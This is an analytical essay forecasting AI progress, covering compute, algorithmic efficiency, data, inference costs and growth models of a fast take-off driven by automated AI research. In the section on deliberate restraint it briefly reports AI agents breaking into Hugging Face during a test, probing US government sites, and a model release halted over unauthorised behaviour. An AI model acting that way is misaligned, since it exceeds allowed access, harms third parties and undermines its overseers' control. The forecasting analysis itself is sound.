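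For a while, the leading companies can expand their compute faster than the world's supply grows, because they don't yet use most of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If OpenAI started at 12.5% and its compute grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year. It would reach 100% at the end of 2028, so OpenAI's growth would have to slow well before then.

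Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in training compute. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch's estimate that runs have lengthened about 1.5-fold a year. But a run that lasts much more than a year risks being out of date when it finishes, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as a soft ceiling. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.3-fold.

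The electricity used for training is also growing, by about twofold a year according to Heffernan. At that rate, it would grow 32-fold in five years. The largest data centres already draw almost a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and a new site of that size takes about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, which works out at about 2.2-fold growth a year. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, but they would still need the same total power.

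Epoch AI is more optimistic than these sums suggest. For a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, it extrapolated the growth of compute, power and data to 2030 and looked for bottlenecks. According to its *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, it judged that the bottlenecks in each case could probably be overcome. In November 2026 it still thought the trends appeared set to continue through 2030. This work is good evidence that growth isn't about to hit a physical limit, though it doesn't cover 2031. It is weaker evidence that companies will keep spending, because they may decide that something they can build isn't worth the price.

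Capabilities have also risen without much larger training runs. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 for *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that a run that kept to the old trend would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. GPT-5 still scored far above GPT-4.5 on the ECI, which means that much of the improvement came from something other than pretraining compute.

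### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If efficiency triples annually, a result that took 900 chips one year takes 300 the next and 100 the year after. Estimates of the actual rate vary widely.

The lowest estimates come from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which holds data and model size fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the price of reaching a given benchmark score and removes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Ho and colleagues used their capability scale, and Anson Ho added a personal best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The highest estimates are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at the cheapest model to reach each score.

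| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | about 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Training models at the frontier of capability | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | All training, with better data | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with scores already reached | 16- to 60-fold |

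The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out most of the benefit of better data, while MIRI's includes everything that reduces the compute needed to repeat an old result. Repeating a result is easier than achieving it first, partly because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a strong one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

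*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found the same contrast between leaders and followers. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, fell 50-fold over the period studied. But training compute for the top-scoring models rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than better algorithms contributed. A forecast of when the first AGI will arrive should therefore use an estimate for leading models. MIRI's 60-fold figure is more relevant to how soon others could copy it.

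The conversion from capability to compute causes another large part of the disagreement. Ho and colleagues assume that

C = k × log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from families of Meta's LLaMA models, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. If k is small, more compute can't explain much of the progress, and the formula credits better algorithms with the rest. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives an estimate of fourfold a year, and the LLaMA 3.1 family alone gives twentyfold. Three families of models are a thin basis for a figure that so many forecasts depend on.

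Several estimates agree on threefold, but their agreement may be partly a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known ones, in which the compute or cost for a given result halves every six to eight months. One is for training compute, another is a guess by Dario Amodei, and the third is for the price of running models.

Efficiency gains may themselves depend on growing compute. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and could explain less than a hundredfold gain at that scale. They then compared transformers, the networks behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The transformer's advantage grew with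 model size. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, researchers attributed 88% of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct, measured in logarithms, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. If this is right, much of the measured efficiency growth came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, and a slowdown in compute would slow efficiency growth too. But the extrapolation is very uncertain because it covers about five orders of magnitude in compute. It also can't easily explain why capabilities rose in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Anson Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

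Efficiency gains also depend on people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites staff growth at AI laboratories of roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT's release. Another five years at that rate would multiply the staff by about 80, which is hardly possible unless AI systems do much of the research.

### What the growth rates multiply to

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so when training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. The table compares this rate with slower and faster cases. The last column shows how long each case would take to match five years of growth at the recent rate.

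| Compute per year | Efficiency per year | After two years | After five years | Years to reach 759,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×5 | ×3 | ×225 | ×759,000 | 5.0 |
| ×2.5 | ×3 | ×56 | ×23,700 | 6.7 |
| ×2.5 | ×1.7 | ×18 | ×1,390 | 9.4 |
| no growth | ×3 | ×9 | ×243 | 12.3 |
| ×5 | ×10 | ×2,500 | ×313 million | 3.5 |

Five more years at the recent rate would increase effective compute about 759,000-fold, somewhat more than the roughly 300,000-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If compute growth halves to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales are growing, the five-year increase in effective compute falls by a factor of 32, to about 23,700-fold. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so models would still make about three-quarters of the progress in five years and the rest in about twenty more months.

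Progress slows much more if efficiency gains slow along with compute growth, as in the third row. Models would then need more than nine years to make five years' progress. The forecast therefore depends more on whether efficiency gains would continue if compute growth halved than on whether it halves. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms and data alone would raise capabilities by about 0.3 units a year on their scale (range 0.1 to 0.5), compared with 0.55 units for the frontier as a whole. However, they assume that efficiency gains don't depend on the scale of compute.

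### The supply of text

Developers have enlarged their training datasets about 2.5-fold a year on average, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Five more years at that rate would require almost a hundred times as much data, and the amount people write won't grow that much. Bouchard wrote in November 2025 that the data was running out and that credible experts had declared pretraining over or much less important.

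A year later, OpenAI published figures that partly support her. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the *log-perplexity* of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text in documents it hasn't seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the right continuation a typical probability of 37% and GPT-4 gave it 40%. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years after GPT-4, differed little from it on this measure. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reasoning and other later training.

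But pretraining improved sharply in 2026, starting with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's losses are now below 0.8. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on the limits of scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces, which can alter the score, and it concedes that the set of test documents is small. Thezvi doubts that these issues explain the pattern. If they don't, Bouchard correctly described the state of pretraining at OpenAI but was wrong about where it was heading.

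Developers can make up for some of the missing human text. They filter what they have more carefully, generate text with existing models, and build *reinforcement-learning environments*, which are practice tasks that a program can score. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), nearly half of the data company Scale AI's new model-training projects in February 2026 involved such environments. Better models help produce these environments faster, so the supply can grow even if each improvement takes more total work than the one before.

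### Reinforcement learning

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how fast the compute used for reinforcement learning is growing. Anson Ho found too little public data to work out a trend. Early growth was very fast because developers started from almost nothing. In his best-known calculation, Ord worked out what it would take to repeat that growth.

Bouchard relays the finding that scaling up reinforcement learning by as large a factor as developers already have (roughly a million, by her own calculations) would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Users might barely notice the improvement.

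This is a strong argument against expecting a second rise of that size. Even at fivefold a year, a millionfold increase takes more than eight years. The argument doesn't show that progress will stop, because smaller increases are still possible and the calculation holds efficiency fixed. Suppose reinforcement learning became three times as efficient each year, and chips did 1.34 times as much work per unit of electricity each year, which is the recent rate according to Heffernan. After five years, the same effective increase would need about a thousandth of the power, or 0.5% of the world's annual generation. That is still more than a dozen of today's largest data centres would use in a year of continuous running, but it is no longer absurd. However, the threefold figure comes from other parts of AI, and nobody has shown that it applies to reinforcement learning.

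A shortage of tasks that a program can score may be the tighter limit, however much electricity is available.

### Thinking time and agent software

Ord argues that a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but if a model improves because it thinks for longer during inference, somebody has to pay for the extra thinking each time it is used. If most recent gains are of this kind, each new level of ability would also make the work more expensive, and at some point hiring a person would be cheaper.

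The argument is right about the best available performance at any moment, as Astra's $26,000 run on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games showed. But the price of a fixed level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year for frontier models, according to *The Price of Progress*. At that rate, the $26,000 run would cost between $260 and about $1,000 two years later. High inference costs might therefore delay wide use of a new ability by a year or two, which matters for a five-year forecast only if the ability arrives near the end of that period.

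The supply of compute for running agents has also grown fast. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The peak arithmetic speed of the same chips grew only 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster because an agent has to keep a long record of its work in memory, so its speed depends as much on the size and speed of a chip's memory as on the chip's arithmetic, and Nvidia's recent chips have much better memory. Epoch calculates that one GB300 chip can do eight times as much agent work as the older H200, although a test with a real AI model reached only about half the calculated speed. The next generation should bring a gain of about 2.2-fold, and Epoch expects growth to slow.

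No one has measured how fast agent software is improving. This software breaks a large project into steps a model can handle, keeps notes, and gives the model tools. Good software can raise a score dramatically, as OpenAI's memory features did on ARC-AGI-3, but much of that gain comes from removing an obstacle, and a developer can remove each obstacle only once.

### The AAAI survey

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 AI researchers. When asked about scaling up current approaches, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Sceptics often cite this as evidence that AGI is far away.

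The survey is better evidence about whether current methods can produce AGI than about when AGI will arrive. The question named no date, so a researcher who expected one more breakthrough in 2027 and AGI in 2029 could have given the same answer as one who expected AGI in 2100. Respondents also had to decide what counted as a current approach. Reasoning models were six months old at the time, and agents that could do a day's programming didn't exist. Developers also don't rely on scale alone, since much of the growth in effective compute comes from changes in method and data.

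The survey is evidence against the view that bigger versions of early 2025 models would obviously be enough to reach AGI. It gives much less support to Bouchard's odds, because those odds cover AGI by any method and nearly a quarter of the respondents did not consider AGI unlikely even through scaling alone.

### Deliberate restraint

Some AI companies slowed down in 2026, although most forecasts assume they will go as fast as they can. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The Associated Press reported a wider pause in September, after agents had probed US government sites. Later that month OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour. It still released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. In *AI #197*, thezvi found that model more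 intelligent but in many ways less useful.

In late November, Anthropic went further and postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 employees to safety work, in addition to the dozens of technical staff it had already moved, mostly from the teams that train and run its models.

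Delays this short barely affect a five-year forecast. The frontier has been rising by about 14 ECI points a year, so if every company waited six weeks, the frontier would be about 1.6 points lower than otherwise. Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Those small gaps also explain why no company is likely to wait much longer alone. He still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

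Agreed limits could matter far more. Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block the training of a model if they found the risks unacceptable, and that would limit AI that improves AI. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can monitor their models better. It expects new and unpredictable capabilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, and its recent mathematical results came from a model at about 0.76, so a limit could soon constrain developers. Companies would first have to agree on a measure, because perplexities depend on how each company splits text and which documents it tests on.

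Financial pressure could also slow compute growth. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it on serving paying customers. Világgazdaság points out that slower development would let the company earn more from its existing models, so a delay need not hurt shareholders. If investors come to prefer profits to larger training runs, compute growth could fall well below fivefold a year even without legal limits or a chip shortage.

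## How a fast take-off would work

Spending and chip production can't grow at their recent rates for much longer, but software could still improve faster if AI systems did the research. Sceptics doubt this mechanism in the fourth premise of their argument. The idea is sixty years old, and for most of that time people argued for it without numbers.

### From Good to Christiano

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that it might not, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, machines can get better at research and still make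 slower progress.

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff applied *hyperbolic growth* to AI that improves itself, and Genewein and colleagues credit him with being the first to do so. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, whereas in hyperbolic growth the percentage rises as the quantity rises, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. No real quantity does this, because frictions normally slow the growth into an S-shaped curve long before then. Nobody knows at what point they would start to slow automated AI research.

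In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed at which a system's intelligence rises as the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. If effort doubles while difficulty rises by half, progress becomes a third faster. If difficulty doubles too, the speed stays the same. Bostrom thought it plausible that a system could go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks. The ratio is equally compatible with a rise that takes decades, because it doesn't specify how quickly effort or difficulty changes.

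Paul Christiano's 2018 definition of take-off speed uses world output, which economists already measure. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, output now doubles about every 25 years. In a *slow take-off*, it doubles within four years before it ever doubles within one. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, about seven times the present rate. Many take-offs that are slow by Christiano's definition would count as fast in the sceptical argument, where "fast" includes a transition of a few years.

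Christiano expects a slow take-off because anybody who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly worse version a year earlier, and that version would already have been useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a more sudden change, replied that a precursor can exist without being useful. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, for example, the pile was almost critical but produced no useful power.

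### The growth model

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into technical progress. Applied to AI software, it is

growth rate of A = k × (L^a × E^(1−a))^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency (how much a given amount of computing power can achieve), L is research labour, E is the compute available for experiments, and k is a constant. The results depend on the three exponents:

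- a is the weight of labour relative to experiments, between 0 and 1.
- λ allows for researchers who get in each other's way. If λ is 0.8, doubling all research input raises useful output by only 74%.
- β measures how much harder new ideas become. If β is 0.2, the same research effort produces 13% slower growth each time efficiency doubles.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses the same equation, with S in place of A and α in place of a.

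While people do the research, the research workforce grows only as fast as companies can hire. Adding researchers and chips speeds up efficiency growth, and the rising difficulty of the research slows it. These effects can balance for years, which is roughly how efficiency has grown at a steady rate so far.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. If the hardware is fixed, E stays constant, and the equation shrinks to

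growth rate of A = constant × A^(aλ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−aλ) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up if aλ is greater than β and slows down if aλ is smaller.

If a = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, then aλ = 0.4. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles, and useful research output rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or 1.32. If β is 0.2, difficulty rises by a factor of only 1.15. Output grows faster than difficulty, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. Because the times shrink by a constant factor, their sum is finite, and any number of doublings together takes less than 8 times as long as the first.

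If β is 0.6 instead, difficulty rises by a factor of 1.52 with each doubling, while research output still rises by a factor of 1.32, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Progress never stops, but it keeps slowing unless the company buys more chips.

The table gives the total time to reach each level of efficiency, with the first doubling as the unit.

| Gain in efficiency | aλ − β = 0.2 | aλ − β = 0 | aλ − β = −0.2 |
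|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 1,024-fold (10 doublings) | 5.8 | 10 | 20.2 |
| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | 7.2 | 20 | 100.9 |
| Unlimited | 7.7 | never | never |

The length of the first doubling matters as much as the exponents. If efficiency triples each year under human researchers, it doubles every seven and a half months. Davidson and Houlden's middle guess is that full automation would immediately make software progress eight times as fast, cutting the first doubling to about four weeks. A 1,024-fold gain would then take five and a half months in the first case and nineteen months in the last. Human researchers would need more than six years at the old pace.

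So even a take-off that eventually slows down could bring several years of software progress in a year and a half. For a five-year forecast, the size and date of the initial jump matter at least as much as the sign of aλ − β, which writers on both sides often treat as the whole question.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually combine the exponents into one number, r, the *returns to research*. Davidson and Houlden define r as aλ/β, so growth speeds up if r is above 1. The value of r is 2 in the first worked case and 0.67 in the second.

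The best-known estimates come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which covers several kinds of software. It estimates λ/β, the returns to research input as a whole. The returns to AI labour with fixed hardware are λ/β multiplied by labour's weight, a, which the last column takes to be one half. The ranges are 90% intervals.

| Kind of software | Returns to all research input (λ/β) | Returns to labour alone, if a = 0.5 |
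|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.41 to 1.21 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 0.23 to 1.84 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1.28 to 6.90 | 0.64 to 3.45 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 0.25 to 3.10 | 0.12 to 1.55 |

In the middle column, only the interval for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. In the last column, every interval includes values above and below 1. Chess has the best data, and its estimate is below 1 in both columns. These numbers don't rule out an explosion, but they give little reason to expect one. The first worked case, with a = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, requires λ/β to be 4, which is above the top of every interval except the one for SAT solvers.

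But the estimates in the last column assume that better software only makes it possible to run more AI researchers of the same quality. It also makes each researcher smarter, so doubling efficiency might more than double the research labour. Davidson and Houlden adjust the estimates upwards for this and downwards for the shortage of experiment compute. Their adjusted r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump. With an r of 1.2, progress would accelerate only gently. If aλ is 0.4, each doubling would take about 5% less time than the last.

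They then ran many simulations with exponents drawn from these ranges and an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times. The simulations held compute constant and capped software at between 6 and 16 tenfold gains above the first AI that can fully automate AI research, with r falling to zero as software approached the cap. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who are more sceptical, doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one tenfold gain.

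| Progress at the recent overall rate | Chance of fitting it into a year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3. Davidson and Houlden say their model is a back-of-the-envelope calculation that depends heavily on guesswork, especially about how far progress can go before it reaches a ceiling. Their work and an earlier Forethought paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson both draw heavily on research by Besiroglu and his co-authors, so agreement among these studies is weaker confirmation than it seems.

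*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, finds suggestive but highly uncertain evidence of increasing returns, and attributes the uncertainty to weak data and misspecified models. It calls for experiments. For example, a laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and see which teams made more progress. Cunningham and colleagues also want such a trial but acknowledge that it would be expensive. They suggest asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

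### Not enough chips for experiments

AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish, and a million automated researchers would still have to wait for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the other 90%.

The growth model already includes this bottleneck, in a mild form. If labour and experiments have equal weight, a hundredfold increase in labour alone multiplies research input by ten. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates what it would take to double the pace of overall AI progress. Training compute contributes part of that progress and would grow no faster than before, so software has to improve two to three times as fast. With experiment compute fixed, this requires four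 to nine times as much labour, because research input grows with the square root of labour. The faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate of the necessary research uplift to about tenfold. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, an effect that no amount of hiring would match.

The weight of labour may also be less than a half. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, an input's share of spending reflects its weight, and one estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. With a weight of one third, the result in the first worked case drops from 0.2 to about 0.07, which means growth would still accelerate, but only barely.

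The equation may also overstate the effect of labour, because it allows extra labour to make up for missing compute without limit. Suppose instead that adding labour or compute soon becomes useless without more of the other. One such formula, with equal weights, is 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/E). With E fixed at 1, raising L from 1 to 100 less than doubles research input, and even infinite labour only doubles it. Software alone could not then produce an explosion, whatever the values of λ and β.

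The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which formula is right by comparing how AI companies divided their spending between researchers and compute as the relative prices of the two changed. Their results were inconclusive.

Defenders of the mechanism reply that compute would not stay fixed, because capable AI earns money that can buy more chips. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip design and chip production. The last has the longest delays. The reply therefore works for a twenty-year forecast but is weaker for a five-year one, since a factory that opens in year four contributes little by year five.

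A better reply is that automated researchers could choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. That depends on whether lessons from small models carry over to large ones, and work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that many of the most valuable past innovations helped mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If compute is 10 and algorithmic quality is 4, capability is 40. Better algorithms can raise it to 100, and after that only more compute helps. They also suggest that past innovations may be a misleading guide, because developers expected ever more compute and so had little reason to look for ideas that work without it.

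New models also take months to train, which could prevent doublings every few weeks. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which companies use part of each software gain to shorten training runs, and their main conclusion still held.

### Work that AI can't do

Full automation is a strong assumption. If AI makes 90% of the research work instantaneous and people still have to do the other 10% at their old speed, the work as a whole can go at most ten times as fast. If experiments matter as much as labour, a tenfold gain in labour makes software progress about three times as fast. This speed-up would be large, but it would not compound, because further improvements to the AI could not make the work go any faster. The remaining 10% might be what researchers call taste, the ability to pick questions that turn out to matter.

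Something similar can happen inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and they think *growth spurts* are a likely result. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process AI can improve and half from one it can't. Even if AI reduces the first cost to nothing, training becomes only twice as efficient. Some parts also have a ceiling. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Someone measuring progress during a growth spurt would see a steep acceleration and could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

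Companies would then have an enormous incentive to automate the missing parts, as people usually reply, but an incentive doesn't make a problem easy. A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's post sensibly argued that the debate should focus on what blocks automation of the remaining tasks, such as AI's need for many examples and its inability to learn on the job, and on how quickly those obstacles are shrinking. The exponents describe a world in which AI has already replaced the researchers, so they can't be used to predict when that will happen.

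### Whether it takes an AGI to build one

Second Thoughts states the objection most directly. An AI would need creativity, insight and broad competence to lead its own improvement. If those abilities still require several human breakthroughs, as Newman thinks, people would have to build most of the AGI before self-improvement could carry AI beyond it. Bouchard doubts the fourth premise for the same reason.

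But AI research is a single occupation, and it is unusually well suited to automation because researchers do it on computers and can score many of the results automatically. A system could be excellent at it long before it was an AGI. The objection is stronger for the parts of AI research that can't be scored automatically. For example, researchers have no cheap way to test whether a new architecture will work well at a thousand times the scale.

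Cunningham and colleagues build this into their model by separating *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into research, so an acceleration could produce excellent optimisers of AI code and a great deal of mathematics while barely changing most professional work. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but add that a narrow system might discover something with much wider uses, such as a way for models to learn efficiently after deployment, which Bouchard thinks is missing.

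Newman had earlier made a broader argument in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. The Earth still exists in its present form, so in billions of years some limit has always stopped self-reinforcing processes before they ran completely out of control. This is true, and it is a good argument against unlimited growth, but it doesn't help locate the limit. Growth can go a long way before a limit stops it, as when bacteria multiply until they fill a dish.

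### How strong the feedback is now

In September 2026, METR's Cunningham and co-authors tried to measure whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as reaching infinite capability in finite time.

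Their calculation multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. The first is the returns to research, which they get by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The second is the effect of software efficiency on capability. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points on the ECI. The third is the effect of a more capable model on research effort. Given the first two values, each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself.

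A simpler calculation also gives the 15%. At these rates, better algorithms have added about 7 ECI points a year, and research effort had to triple each year to produce them. If people and chips stopped growing, a model 7 points better than the last would have to triple the research effort by itself to keep up that pace, which is about 15% per point, compounded.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold uplift from Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated. The uplift also covers only labour. If labour has half the weight in research effort, a fourfold uplift doubles that effort, which is about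 4% per point.

The finding that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is therefore plausible, but two of its inputs are uncertain. The first is the ratio of 1 for the returns to research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found that dividing growth rates in this way probably overstates returns substantially for chess programs. If it does so for AI as well, the threshold is higher than 15% and the loop is further from sustaining itself. The second is the growth rate of efficiency. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the threshold falls to about 7%. But better algorithms would then have added 15 points a year, slightly more than the frontier has gained from all causes, so that guess doesn't fit the rest of the calculation.

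The more important weakness is that the 9% is an average over a year and a half, while the condition depends on what the next point will add. If the first 8 of the 16 points had contributed nothing and the last 8 everything, the recent figure would be 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect has been rising and a self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a twelvefold uplift from internal models by November, when METR found that the company was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier.

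Other signs are mixed too. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which it probably would not have allowed unless the work was useful. But AI agents left to optimise an algorithm on their own often find the easy gains quickly and then stall. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, gave 8%.

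### AI 2027 as a worked example

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives a dated account of a fast take-off. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain sets out to build AI that is good at AI research, then uses each generation to develop the next. The take-off starts in 2027 with a superhuman coder, which does the work of the company's best engineers faster and more cheaply, while humans still choose most of the research directions. Next comes a superhuman AI researcher, which takes over those choices too. It is followed by a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human expert is twice that expert's lead over a typical researcher at a leading AI company. The last milestone is superintelligence in every cognitive field.

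The forecast behind the story doesn't depend much on estimates of r. For each milestone, it estimates how long human researchers would need to get there without AI assistance, then divides that time by the speed-up that AI at the previous milestone would provide, which shortens a gap of several years to a few months.

Davidson and Houlden converted *AI 2027*'s median forecast into years of progress at the recent rate. The forecast puts eight months between the superhuman coder and the superintelligent AI researcher, which they estimate is about six years of progress. Superintelligence in all fields comes five months later, after perhaps another four years' worth. That makes ten years of progress in thirteen months, an average speed-up of about nine times. Their own model gives roughly a 20% chance of something faster, which makes the *AI 2027* forecast aggressive but not an extreme outlier.

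The scenario's first step, a superhuman coder, is the easiest to dispute. Once such a coder exists and speeds up research several times over, the later steps follow fairly naturally, unless experiment compute runs short or the company slows down on purpose, as Anthropic did in November 2026. But the coder is a strong assumption about one occupation, and the take-off mechanism does not help create it. Its arrival date has to be estimated from the ordinary trend, so a three-year error in that date moves every later milestone by three years.

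### What the theory rules out

Bouchard's strongest objection to the fast take-off argument is that it is consistent with almost any current level of AI performance. People made the same argument before ChatGPT, AlphaGo, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has made it since the 1990s.

The complaint is fair against Good's version. Good's reasoning was as sound in 1965, when computers filled rooms, as it is now, so it can't be evidence that anything will happen within five years. Yudkowsky's version is nearly as hard to test, because it allows the decisive system to arrive without useful precursors. The abilities of present AI therefore don't count for or against it.

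The growth model is easier to prove wrong. If AI did most of the research at the leading companies, inputs grew as before, and software progress got no faster, labour could not matter as much as the model assumes. The model also implies that progress speeds up by less than the research uplift behind it, so a company that doubled its pace with a research uplift of only 1.5 must have had some other source of progress. If r is below 1, software progress on fixed hardware would slow down after the initial jump, and *AI 2027*'s later stages could not happen without a rapid expansion of compute. Even the optimistic simulations have an upper limit, and Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress won't run at 30 times the recent pace for a whole year without a major change of method.

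The theory also implies that models can be driving a take-off only if they already help AI researchers. That requires a narrower kind of performance than Bouchard had in mind, since a model that loses at hangman may still be able to improve training code. When Bouchard wrote, in early 2025, there was no clear evidence that models were helping researchers, so the growth model did not then support a claim that a take-off had begun.

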